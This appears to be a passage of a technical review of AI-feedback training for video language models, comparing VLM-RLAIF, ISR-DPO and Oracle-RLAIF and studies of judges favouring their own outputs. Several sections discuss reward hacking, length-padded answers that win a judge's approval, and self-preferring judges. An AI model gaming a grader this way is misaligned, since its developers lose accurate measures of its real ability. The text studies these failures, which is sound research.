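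Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found a related effect in text models. They trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then had both large models judge the two copies' answers. On average, a judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own answers was about 24% above the mean of both judges' win rates for that copy. The effect was close to zero when they paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, so a shared source does not always distort the grade.

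The new benchmark also uses the same cutoff as the training labels, a score of 3. On the MSVD videos, the share of answers scoring at least 3 rose by 6.65 percentage points after DPO, but the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. Moving that many answers above the cutoff should have raised the average by at least 0.07, so some other answers must have scored lower. The same pattern appears on the TGIF videos but not on the other five sources. The pairs trained the policy to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones, but not excellent answers over acceptable ones.

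Zhang and colleagues recommend using the benchmark only for developing models and treating its results as "indicative rather than definitive". They used it to choose their best model before running the older tests, so the labeller's preferences influenced which model they reported on those tests.

The same benchmark also gives some idea of how good a reward model the labels would produce. Zhang and colleagues used the score that the DPO formula implies for each answer to choose among answers sampled from the SFT model. On MSRVTT videos, accuracy rose from 43.3% for a single sampled answer to about 62% for the best-scoring of 64. The SFT model reached 57.8% when it gave its most likely answer, and the trained policy reached 68.3%. The labels therefore produced a usable score, although the model that supplied them also judged whether the answers were correct.

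The gains look narrower in a retest by another group. In *VistaDPO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the LLaVA-Hound method to a different video model, PLLaVA. PLLaVA's scores rose by 5.7 points on MSVD-QA, 11.1 on MSRVTT-QA and 2.4 on TGIF-QA, but fell by 1.6 on ActivityNet-QA. On the longer written answers that Ahn and colleagues used to test VLM-RLAIF, correctness stayed at 3.2 out of 5. On yes/no questions from EventHallusion, which tests whether a model invents events, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 45.7%.

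Style has little effect on the grade for a yes/no question, so this drop suggests that the higher scores on open-ended questions do not reflect a general improvement in grounding. However, Huang and colleagues were presenting a rival method and stood to benefit from a weak baseline. The pairs also contained LLaVA-Hound's answers, not PLLaVA's, and the labels may be less useful to a model that makes different mistakes.

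## ISR-DPO: nine rounds of answering, judging and retraining

VLM-RLAIF's policy improved only after the judge had finished labelling. If answering and judging draw on the same abilities, a model that gets better at answering may also judge better, and its new labels could then improve its answers further. Its mistakes could also build up this way.

### Letting the judge change

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this with text. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. DPO on these pairs produced a new model, which wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

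Judge accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.4% after one round of self-judging and to 81.7% after two. This 3-point gain is small compared with the 13.6 points from the scoring examples, which were kept only when they agreed with human rankings. It also may not be reliable. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a version of the method that controls for answer length, and its judge agreed with people about 63%, 64%, 60% and 61% of the time over four rounds.

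The average length of the answers also increased, by 42% in the first self-judged round and by 64% in the second. GPT-4 preferred the later models' answers, as did the researchers in a small blind comparison, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might partly explain this preference. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved least, which they took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

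### One round of ISR-DPO

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) brought the method to video in *ISR-DPO*, where ISR stands for "iterative self-retrospective". They first trained LLaVA-Hound's 7B SFT model by DPO on the 17,000 pairs that ChatGPT had labelled for LLaVA-Hound, and they call the result the round 1 model. The model judges its own answers only from round 2 onwards, so it trains on self-judged pairs in eight of the nine rounds.

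Every round uses the same 17,000 videos and questions. The current model samples two new answers to each question, then looks at the video again and rewrites the description it gave in the previous round:

c_t ~ π_t(V, c_(t−1))

Here V is the video, π_t is the model in round t, c_t is its new description, and ~ means the model samples the description with some randomness. The rewriting prompt includes a warning that the old description may contain irrelevant words and an instruction to write a more accurate and detailed one that is still concise. The model then receives the video, the question, both answers and c_t, and picks the better answer, following an instruction worded like VLM-RLAIF's. DPO on these choices produces π_(t+1).

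Rewriting a description can overturn an early claim. In one example, the fish in a video are identified as Betta fish in the first description and as goldfish in the fifth. The ninth adds that one may be a Ryukin or an Oranda, two fancy varieties of goldfish. Ahn and colleagues present this as a description becoming better grounded, but they don't count how often descriptions improved or got worse across the dataset.

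Such a recursion can correct occasional mistakes, but it also moves descriptions towards the model's usual interpretation of a clip, even when that interpretation is wrong. Suppose half of the first descriptions are right, and each rewrite corrects a wrong description 30% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time. After eight rewrites, about 85% would be right. If the two rates were reversed, as they might be for a kind of clip that the model usually misreads, only about 15% would be right. The real rates would also shift as the model changes.

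Unlike a single round of DPO, ISR-DPO also appears to update the reference model, which limits how far the policy can drift, in each round. If so, the penalty keeps each model close to the previous one rather than to the original SFT model, and eight small changes can take the policy far from where it started.

### Plausible wording and longer answers

Ahn and colleagues introduced the descriptions to counter two failures. First, the judge tends to rely on its language model's prior knowledge instead of the video. If a video shows a kitchen, an answer that mentions a stove sounds plausible whether or not a stove is visible, and a judge that gives plausibility too much weight will reward good guesses. Second, the judge tends to favour longer answers. DPO then makes longer answers more likely, so both candidates in the next round are longer and the judge again picks the longer one. Even a slight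 preference can therefore have a large effect after several rounds.

Ahn and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a beauty video and the question of why it suggests lip gloss instead of lipstick. On-screen text says that lip gloss is easier to touch up. The round 1 answer is that lip gloss is implied to be easier to apply and less messy. The round 9 answer repeats this and quotes the on-screen text, then adds remarks about "on-the-go touch-ups" and what the video seems to be promoting. They call such additions "verbosity hallucination".

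The example is less clear-cut than the paper suggests, because only the longer answer contains the reason given in the reference answer. A judge could reasonably prefer it despite the padding. Length bias is hard to remove partly because some of the extra words in longer answers are correct.

Other examples show more obvious errors. Ahn and colleagues compared ISR-DPO with plain self-rewarding, which runs the same rounds but gives the judge no description. When asked for the weight of a discus, the plain version's round 9 model gave three weights, 5, 5.5 and 6 kg, and attributed them to on-screen text. The text read 1.5 kg, and ISR-DPO answered correctly. In another video, the plain version mistook a long jump for a sprint and described the athlete crossing a finish line.

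The length curves support the same conclusion. As the rounds go on, plain self-rewarding chooses longer answers than ISR-DPO does, both in absolute terms and relative to the rejected answers. ISR-DPO's answers to the test questions are also shorter. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the description makes the judge decide by the content of the video rather than by length. A simpler explanation also fits the curves. The judge may prefer answers written in the style of the description, which the prompt asks the model to keep concise. ISR-DPO's answers still contain padding. When asked what kind of chips are on a plate, the model adds that tortilla chips are a popular accompaniment to dips.

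### Scores over nine rounds

Ahn and colleagues tested the models on LLaVA-Hound's benchmark, with ChatGPT as the grader. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is for plain self-rewarding.

| Test | SFT model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 9, no descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet-QA | 66.62 | 75.58 | 81.62 | 82.99 | 81.96 |
| VIDAL-QA | 60.50 | 70.07 | 77.33 | 79.00 | 76.71 |
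| WebVid-QA | 71.07 | 80.74 | 86.92 | 88.11 | 87.24 |
| MSVD-QA | 66.99 | 74.33 | 79.63 | 80.36 | 78.73 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 57.82 | 68.18 | 74.07 | 75.42 | 73.42 |
| TGIF-QA | 66.13 | 73.57 | 77.52 | 78.58 | 77.10 |
| SSV2-QA | 35.07 | 48.91 | 53.13 | 54.66 | 54.34 |
| Average | 60.6 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 75.6 |

Accuracy rose on every test between rounds 1 and 5 and again by round 9, though Ahn and colleagues report a dip on MSRVTT at round 7. The average gain was 5.5 points by round 5 and another 1.3 points over the next four rounds.

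The eight self-judged rounds together added 6.8 points, less than the 9.6 added by the single earlier round on ChatGPT's labels. The comparison is a little unfair to the self-judge, since early gains are usually easier. But the self-judge also started from a model that ChatGPT's labels had already improved, and no run tested self-judging without those labels.

Extra training time probably doesn't explain the later gains. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked after about two and a half passes through the original 17,000 pairs, so repeating those pairs would probably not have added another 6.8 points. The gains more likely came from the new answers and verdicts, but it is unclear whether these improved the model's understanding of videos or only made its answers more acceptable to ChatGPT.

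ChatGPT's grades are weak evidence on this point, because ChatGPT also labelled the round 1 pairs and relied on GPT-4V's captions for both tasks. The average grade also rose much less than the accuracy figures suggest, from 3.02 to 3.11 out of 5. This rise is about what we would expect if most of the newly accepted answers had moved from a 2 to a 3 and the other answers' grades had not changed.

From round 1 to round 9, accuracy also rose on three older tests with short reference answers, from 80.1% to 85.8% on MSVD-QA, from 69.8% to 78.7% on MSRVTT-QA and from 61.0% to 67.8% on TGIF-QA. These references don't come from GPT-4V, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. But a language model again decides whether an answer matches, and an answer that mentions more things is more likely to include the expected word. The tests are also fairly easy. *Sparrow* (2024), a later paper on training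 video models, leaves out MSVD-QA and TGIF-QA partly because their questions often need only shallow perception.

### A retest with multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests remove most of the effect of style, because a program can compare the chosen option with an answer key. *VideoPASTA* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) tested LLaVA-Hound-DPO and ISR-DPO (listed under its earlier name, i-SRT) on seven benchmarks that mostly use this format. LLaVA-Hound-DPO is a good stand-in for the round 1 model, because both started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs, and their averages in the benchmark above differ by only about 0.01 points.

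| Test | LLaVA-Hound-DPO | ISR-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 55.5 | 56.0 | +0.5 |
| PerceptionTest | 45.1 | 47.0 | +1.9 |
| NeXTQA | 61.6 | 63.0 | +1.4 |
| MVBench | 36.6 | 36.3 | −0.3 |
| MLVU | 41.1 | 39.9 | −1.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 36.7 | 38.2 | +1.5 |
| VideoMME | 34.2 | 34.7 | +0.5 |

The average gain is 0.6 points, compared with 6.8 when ChatGPT graded open-ended answers. If Kulkarni and Fazli tested the final model, this difference is the strongest evidence that the rising scores do not reflect a general improvement in video understanding.

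This comparison is not conclusive. Several of the benchmarks use long videos, and both models score so low on them that a modest improvement could be hard to detect. Training on written answers may also improve a model's explanations without helping it choose between options. Kulkarni and Fazli were presenting a competing method, but they ran both models with the same evaluation software, and a bias in favour of their own method would not obviously shrink the gap between the other two.

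### What the descriptions add

The descriptions are the main new idea in ISR-DPO, but plain self-rewarding, which repeats the self-judging without them, accounts for 5.4 of the 6.8 points gained after round 1, or about 80%.

Ahn and colleagues also compared ways of writing the descriptions. In one version, the judge used the first round's description throughout. In another, the model wrote a new description each round without seeing the old one.

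| Description given to the judge | Average accuracy at round 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6 |
| Fixed after the first round | 76.2 |
| New each round | 75.8 |
| Rewritten from the previous round | 77.0 |

Rewriting did best on all seven tests, but the margins are small and each version has only one reported result per test, so chance could explain some of the differences. The gain over using no description was largest on VIDAL-QA (2.3 points) and smallest on SSV2-QA (0.3 points). SSV2 consists of short clips of people handling objects, where the exact movement matters, so a description that captured movement well should have helped there.

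Surprisingly, the fixed descriptions beat the new ones on six of the seven tests, although later and supposedly better models wrote the new ones. If the model had become much better at interpreting the videos over the rounds, new descriptions should have become more useful to the judge. Ahn and colleagues suggest that each new description can shift attention to different, irrelevant parts of the video. That may be right, but it implies that the model's descriptions were still unreliable after several rounds of training.

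### Checking the judge against people

Unlike the VLM-RLAIF paper, *ISR-DPO* reports how often the judge agreed with people. Ahn and colleagues took 100 questions from a video question-answering dataset and recruited 15 annotators per question through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The annotators saw the video frames and a reference answer, then chose the better of two answers from ISR-DPO. The judge with descriptions agreed with them 75.0% of the time, and the plain self-judge 59.0%.

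With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points. The 75% is clearly above the 50% that guessing would give, but the 59% is not. The 16-point difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Using 15 annotators per question makes each human verdict more reliable but doesn't make up for the small number of questions.

The annotators were told to check accuracy against the video, but also to penalise unnecessary sentences and irrelevant detail. A judge that favours long answers would disagree with them even if it had understood the video perfectly, so some of the 16 points may reflect different preferences about length instead of different grounding in the video. GPT-4 preferred ISR-DPO's round 9 answers to plain self-rewarding's on every test, but it was also told to penalise irrelevant sentences, so length may explain part of that result too.

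The plain self-judge's low agreement with human choices is surprising given the scores. If the human choices are correct, a judge with 59% accuracy labels 18 more pairs correctly than incorrectly in every 100, while a judge with 75% accuracy labels 50 more, nearly three times as many. Yet the accuracy gain was only a quarter larger for the model trained with the better judge. A small surplus of correct labels may be enough when there are 17,000 pairs per round. Alternatively, much of the gain may have come from changes that ChatGPT rewards but that have little to do with which answer was right. A run with random labels would help separate these explanations, but Ahn and colleagues don't report one.

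### Other models that train in rounds

Later work on images has tended to combine the model's own verdict with another signal. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11B image model as a judge over four rounds. For open-ended questions, the model wrote one answer and then a second with deliberate errors, such as describing a busy downtown as a quiet suburb, so the researchers knew which answer should win before the judge saw the pair. They trained the next judge only on verdicts where the current judge chose that answer regardless of which one it saw first.

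On VL-RewardBench, a test of image judges, the judge's accuracy went from 38.3% to 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and finally 53.8%, about the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the test's hallucination section, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 42.6% in the third round and only partly recovered in the fourth. On one set of image captions in a second benchmark, the judge ended less accurate than it began. Progress was uneven even though the judge could not change the labels it learned from.

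*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) grounds the model's own scores in another way, by correcting them with a measure of how relevant each sentence is to the image. *VL-GenRM* (2025) uses separate vision models to help build the preference pairs. *VideoSAVi* (2024), the most similar work on video, has a model criticise and revise its own answers before DPO. A revised answer can be better than either of two sampled answers, but the criticism still comes from the model that made the mistake.

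Ahn and colleagues never froze ISR-DPO's judge, so their results don't show whether it is better for the judge to change along with the policy. The round 1 model might have labelled all the later answers just as well. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a changing judge with a frozen one in a text experiment with deliberately corrupted labels. When 72% of the initial labels were right, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points over the next two rounds with the changing judge, and by 0.1 with the frozen one. ISR-DPO's scores did not collapse in this way.

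## Oracle-RLAIF: an outside ranker replaces the self-trained reward model

To find out how much self-judging contributed to VLM-RLAIF, one could start from the same SFT model and have an unrelated model do the judging. Shi and colleagues came close to this experiment in October 2025 with Oracle-RLAIF. They took the 7B SFT model that Ahn and colleagues had published, dropped the reward model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they call the oracle, rank the model's answers. They also retested VLM-RLAIF as a baseline, and we may learn more about self-judging from that retest than from the new system.

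### Five answers in order

For each question, the SFT model samples five answers. GPT-4o, which did not write the answers, receives them with the frames that the SFT model used, but without context captions. It must rank the answers from best to worst without ties. The ChatGPT judge in LLaVA-Hound could not look at the frames.

A ranking of five answers contains ten pairwise comparisons, so each question yields much more information than a single preference pair. But a ranking does not show how far apart the answers are in quality. GPT-4o has to name a best answer even if all five are wrong, and VLM-RLAIF's "least wrong" instruction has the same limitation.

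Shi and colleagues chose rankings because a reward model is expensive to train and has to produce scores on a consistent scale, whereas almost any capable model can rank answers. But paying for GPT-4o's rankings also adds up. They trained for two passes over 99,000 videos with prompts, which means about 198,000 ranking requests if GPT-4o ranks every group of answers afresh, and each request includes a set of video frames. A reward model costs more at the start, but its owner can then run it without paying for each request.

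### From an order to an update

The training method, GRPO_rank, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO uses. The difference between an answer's reward and the average is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

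GRPO_rank has no rewards to average, so it compares two rankings of the five answers. The first orders them by the policy's log-probabilities, from highest to lowest. The second is GPT-4o's ranking, which the method treats as correct. The method calculates each answer's penalty from the difference between its positions in the two rankings.

The penalty uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from search-engine research that gives more weight to mistakes near the top of a list. It equals 1 for a perfect placement and falls as the placement gets worse. The penalty is

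δ = 1 − nDCG

and the advantage of an answer is the group's average penalty minus its own:

advantage = average δ − δ.

Shi and colleagues work through an example in which GPT-4o ranks an answer first. They count ranks from 0, so the answer's true rank is 0. The table lists the penalty and advantage for each rank the policy might give it.

| Place in the policy's order | nDCG | Penalty | Advantage |
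|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | +0.2887 |
| 1 | 0.7925 | 0.2075 | +0.0812 |
| 2 | 0.6667 | 0.3333 | −0.0446 |
| 3 | 0.5805 | 0.4195 | −0.1308 |
| 4 | 0.5170 | 0.4830 | −0.1943 |

The nDCG values fit the formula log₂(r + 2)/(r + 1), where r is the policy's rank for GPT-4o's favourite, counted from 0. If the policy ranks the favourite second (r = 1), nDCG is log₂(3)/2, or 0.7925, and the penalty is 0.2075. Moving it from r = 3 to r = 4 adds only 0.0635 to the penalty. The standard discount, 1/log₂(r + 2), would give a larger penalty, 0.369, for ranking the favourite second.

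The average of 0.2887 in this example is over the table's five rows, which are five possible placements of one answer. In training, the average would be over the five answers in a group, so the advantages would differ. If the policy already ranked the answers in the same order as GPT-4o, every penalty and advantage would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

Suppose the answer GPT-4o ranks first in this example is the one the policy is least likely to give. Its advantage is −0.1943, so under the standard GRPO rule the update would make the best answer even less likely. An answer that both models rank last would have a penalty of 0, and in a group with other misplacements it would become more likely. Near the top of the policy's order, the update would still make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Since the policy gives those answers most often, training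 could improve the model overall. But if GRPO_rank does apply the advantage in the standard way, it is poorly suited to teaching the model a correct answer that it rarely gives, which is what an outside judge should be most useful for.

Shi and colleagues also varied the number of answers per question. Performance generally improved from three answers to five, then dropped with ten. GPT-4o may rank answers less reliably when it has to separate ten similar ones, though Shi and colleagues did not test this.

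### Retraining VLM-RLAIF

For the baseline, Shi and colleagues retrained VLM-RLAIF from the published SFT model, using the reward model that Ahn and colleagues had released. They tested it on three of the original question-answering tests, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the grader. They also trained Oracle-DPO, for which GPT-4o chose the better of two answers and DPO replaced GRPO_rank. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

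| Test | SFT model | VLM-RLAIF, retrained | Oracle-DPO | Oracle-RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 67.2 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 73.5 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 52.4 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 60.8 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 44.1 | 46.1 | 40.1 | 48.0 |

Oracle-RLAIF gained 6.3, 8.4 and 3.9 points over the SFT model on the three tests, while the retrained VLM-RLAIF gained 1.3, 1.8 and 2.0. Ahn and colleagues had reported gains of 9 to 13 points for the original VLM-RLAIF, and its scores in that paper were higher than Oracle-RLAIF's on all three tests. The outside ranker therefore looks much better than the self-trained reward model only when compared with the retrained copy.

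The reproduction may be poor. It scores below the published results by 7.9 points on MSVD-QA, 8.8 on MSRVTT-QA and 11.2 on ActivityNet-QA, losing most of the original gain. Shi and colleagues call the loss slight and attribute it to a few key scripts missing from the public code.

Shi and colleagues also changed the settings to allow more updates. Ahn and colleagues made one pass through the data in batches of 256, while Shi and colleagues made four passes in batches of 64, which makes about 16 times as many batches. The extra updates could help a policy that had not finished learning, but they also give it more time to learn answers that a fixed reward model wrongly scores highly.

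For ActivityNet-QA, Shi and colleagues offer another explanation. They write that Ahn and colleagues used captions of ActivityNet videos to train the reward model, which would give the original system an unfair advantage on a test drawn from the same videos. Shi and colleagues say they left this data out. The overlap may well have helped the original system, but it cannot explain the large shortfalls on the other two tests. It is also unclear how Shi and colleagues could have left the data out, since they used the released reward model, which was already trained. Oracle-RLAIF's 99,000 training items may even come from the same collection, because Shi and colleagues give almost the same number for the ActivityNet data.

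Perhaps Oracle-RLAIF means that captions were left out of the reward model's input. The paper describes the model as trained on captions, although the scoring prompt that Ahn and colleagues published doesn't include any. If the released model was trained to use captions, its scores would be less reliable without them, and the retrained policy would perform worse for a reason unrelated to self-judging.

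Even the small gains of the retrained copy are uncertain. The SFT model's scores in the table are identical to those Ahn and colleagues published in 2024, so Shi and colleagues probably copied them instead of grading the model again. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the version of ChatGPT used for grading could move the same model's average by more than 11 points. If the grader had changed in the meantime, a difference of one or two points would mean very little.

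### The original model on multiple-choice questions

Shi and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their second experiment. They tested the 7B model that the original group had released, SNUMPR's *VLM-RLAIF*, on Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark. They did not retrain the model or use a language model to grade its answers. Video-MME's videos also did not come from existing test collections, so they are less likely to overlap with the training data. Shi and colleagues consider this their most meaningful experiment.

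The evaluation used the benchmark's short and medium-length videos. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The last column shows Oracle-RLAIF with PaliGemma 2, an openly available 10-billion-parameter model from Google, as the ranker instead of GPT-4o.

| Type of question | SFT model | VLM-RLAIF, original | Oracle-DPO | Oracle-RLAIF, GPT-4o | Oracle-RLAIF, PaliGemma 2 |
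|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 48.2 | 38.8 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions | 32.9 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| Objects | 39.5 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 42.1 |
| Space | 43.3 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 |
| Attributes | 39.5 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Counting | 19.6 | 19.4 | 27.1 | 29.5 | 26.6 |
| On-screen text | 34.5 | 34.6 | 38.1 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Summarising | 50.1 | 49.4 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
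| Overall | 37.5 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 39.9 |

The original VLM-RLAIF scored 36.9%, 0.6 points below the SFT model it was trained from. That difference is too small to show that training on self-judged labels did any harm, because with about 1,800 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about three points between two equally good models. But the result makes a large improvement unlikely. If AI feedback had improved the model's understanding of videos by anything like the 9 to 13 points in the original tests, some of that gain should have appeared here. Kulkarni and Fazli's retest of ISR-DPO, also mostly multiple-choice, gave a similar result.

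VLM-RLAIF did worst, relative to the SFT model, on questions about time, where its accuracy was 9.4 points lower. Yet ChatGPT's grades for VLM-RLAIF's written answers had risen most for the order of events. A model can learn to write answers that sound more precise about sequence without getting the sequence right more often. However, the score for one type of question is less certain than the overall score because it is based on fewer questions.

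This fall also makes one of Oracle-RLAIF's gains look larger than it is. Shi and colleagues point out that their system beat VLM-RLAIF by 11.3 points on questions about time, but beat the SFT model by only 1.9. Its gains over the SFT model were larger on objects and counting, at 9.5 and 9.9 points. On questions about space, Oracle-RLAIF did no better than the SFT model, and on summarising it did 2.1 points worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that such questions are more ambiguous, which makes a ranking less useful, and give the example of a question about which holiday a video was probably recorded on.

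### Separating the judge from the algorithm

Oracle-RLAIF differs from VLM-RLAIF in both its judge and its training method, so comparing the two can't show which change mattered. Three of the other runs help separate the effects of these changes.

Oracle-DPO uses the same judge as Oracle-RLAIF, GPT-4o, but trains on its preferences with ordinary DPO. It scored 41.4% on Video-MME, 3.9 points above the SFT model, while Oracle-RLAIF gained 5.7 points. The 1.8-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Most of the improvement on this test seems to come from the judge.

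On the tests that GPT-3.5-Turbo graded, however, Oracle-DPO scored 7.6 to 8.8 points lower than Oracle-RLAIF, and lower than the SFT model on two of the three. This suggests that the training method mattered a great deal. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lower scores to its learning from one pair of answers per question instead of five ranked answers. They expect DPO to overtake the SFT model with more training, but did not train it for longer.

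It is hard to see why DPO would improve a model on multiple-choice questions but make it worse at short open-ended ones. DPO may have changed the style of the answers in a way that made the grader less likely to accept them. For instance, GPT-4o may favor fuller answers, while GPT-3.5-Turbo checked for a match with a short reference. If so, part of Oracle-RLAIF's lead over Oracle-DPO on these tests is also due to answer style.

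In another run, Shi and colleagues kept GRPO_rank but replaced GPT-4o with the VLM-RLAIF reward model, sorting the five answers by its scores and treating that order as the true one. This is the most direct comparison of GPT-4o with the self-trained reward model, because everything else stays the same. A chart of the results shows that training with GPT-4o's rankings did as well or better on every test.

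However, Shi and colleagues report this comparison only on the three tests graded by a language model. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo both come from OpenAI and may prefer similar answers, which would favour the model trained with GPT-4o. Running the same two models on Video-MME would have been more informative. Sorting also discards the gaps between the reward model's scores, so GRPO_rank uses less of the reward model's output than PPO does.

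With PaliGemma 2 as the ranker, Oracle-RLAIF scored 39.9% on Video-MME, 3.3 points lower than with GPT-4o and 2.4 points higher than the SFT model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model performs better when the oracle is more capable. That is plausible, but they compared only two oracles, and they gave PaliGemma 2 a simpler prompt because it is much smaller.

The PaliGemma 2 result matters for self-judging because this judge is not much larger than the 7B model it was used to train, and is smaller than the 13B reward model in VLM-RLAIF. The 2.4-point gain could be due to chance. If it is real, a judge can be useful without being far stronger than the answering model, and using a different model may be enough to catch some of the answering model's regular mistakes. But training with PaliGemma 2 also made the model about four points worse on both spatial questions and summarising, so the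 judge may have introduced regular mistakes of its own.

### Why self-judged training might not help here

Shi and colleagues suggest that VLM-RLAIF did no better than the SFT model because of reward hacking. They argue that reward models tend to reward length or particular keywords instead of an understanding of the video, and often can't distinguish wrong answers that look correct from ones that are correct. They add that the SFT model stayed close to training data that people had curated. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by measuring whether the reward model's scores rose with answer length. Describing the training data as curated by people is also too generous, since ChatGPT wrote the questions and answers for more than half of the SFT model's examples.

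Oracle-RLAIF also claims to avoid the biases of reward models. It has no reward model, but GPT-4o can be biased too, and its rankings would pass those biases directly to the policy.

The result can be explained without reward hacking. In the simplified weightlifting example, a self-judge made the model give its usual answer more often. This helps when answers are sampled with some randomness, because fewer of them are wrong by chance. On a multiple-choice test, a model would normally give the option it assigns the highest probability, which is already its usual answer, so more consistency would help little. To score higher, the model has to change its usual answer on some videos, which requires labels with information that its usual answers lack.

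The test's multiple-choice format could also have lowered the score. Training on long written answers might make a model worse at picking one of four options even if it understands the videos as well as before. Oracle-RLAIF also trained on written answers and its score rose, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because the two policies may have learned to write differently.

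All of these figures come from one group, which was presenting a competing method and had reason to accept a weak baseline. The Video-MME comparison is the least affected by this and the easiest to check. SNUMPR has made the 7B model public, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run it and the SFT model on the same questions. Running GRPO_rank with the SFT model itself ranking the five answers would take more compute, but comparing that run with the PaliGemma 2 one would show more directly whether using a different model as the judge helps.

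## Self-preference and shared errors: tests of models that judge themselves

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a different judge may do better than a model judging itself, but they don't show why. "Circular" can refer to two separate problems. One is self-preference bias, in which a judge favours its own answers over equally good answers from other models. The other is shared error, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake or be fooled by it. VLM-RLAIF and ISR-DPO only compared two answers from the same model, so the judge had no other model's answers to treat unfairly. Shared error is the more serious threat to both methods, but it has been studied less. Both training experiments described below used text, so they show what can go wrong when a model judges itself but not how often it goes wrong with video.

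### Models scoring their own captions

A model may give its own captions high marks because they are good. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) devised the philautia score (from the Greek for self-love) to separate bias from quality. They had 12 models write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

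The average scores form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Some judges give much higher scores than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.82 on average and Molmo gave 0.49. Koyama and colleagues therefore rescaled each column to have the same mean and spread, which removes these differences between judges. They then rescaled each row in the same way to remove differences in caption quality. A model's philautia score is the resulting value in the cell where it judges its own captions. A score of 2 means that the model rates its captions two standard deviations higher than the average judge does.

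All 12 models had positive scores, with or without the human captions. The table shows 11 of them.

| Model | With human captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
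| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

With 12 judges, the score can't go above about 3.3, so InternVL was nearly alone in rating its own captions so highly. The score doesn't measure the bias in marks, and one unusual judge can distort it. LLaVA-1.5 marked Qwen2.5-VL's captions so harshly that it widened the spread of marks for them. Leaving LLaVA-1.5 out raises Qwen2.5-VL's score with human captions from 0.49 to 0.93.

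Human captions had no consistent effect on bias, though they might be expected to hold every judge to the same standard. Six of the models in the table showed more bias with the captions, four showed less, and InternVL hardly changed.

Some models also favoured related models. Four of the 12 use a Qwen language model, and in 9 of the 12 possible pairings among those four, the judge rated the other model's captions higher than the average judge did. Without human captions for reference, LLaVA-1.5 gave two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, scores of 1.40 and 1.30, about as high as the 1.26 it gave itself. LLaVA-NeXT reuses the layers that connect LLaVA-1.5's encoder to its language model, and some of LLaVA-1.5's training data. Ahn and colleagues built VLM-RLAIF's judge from LLaVA, so it belongs to this family too. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although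 they have no known common origin, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-4o to show why.

The philautia score measures a mixture of self-preference and shared error. In one example, Gemini described a stack of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have preferred its own wording, or it may have mistaken the wood for beehives again when judging the caption, and the score rises in both cases.

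### What text-only studies add

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with the majority verdict of three other models, and treated the majority verdict as correct. Qwen models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of a 70B Llama model. The 0.5B Qwen model chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the majority did, while the 14B model did so 2.1 points more often.

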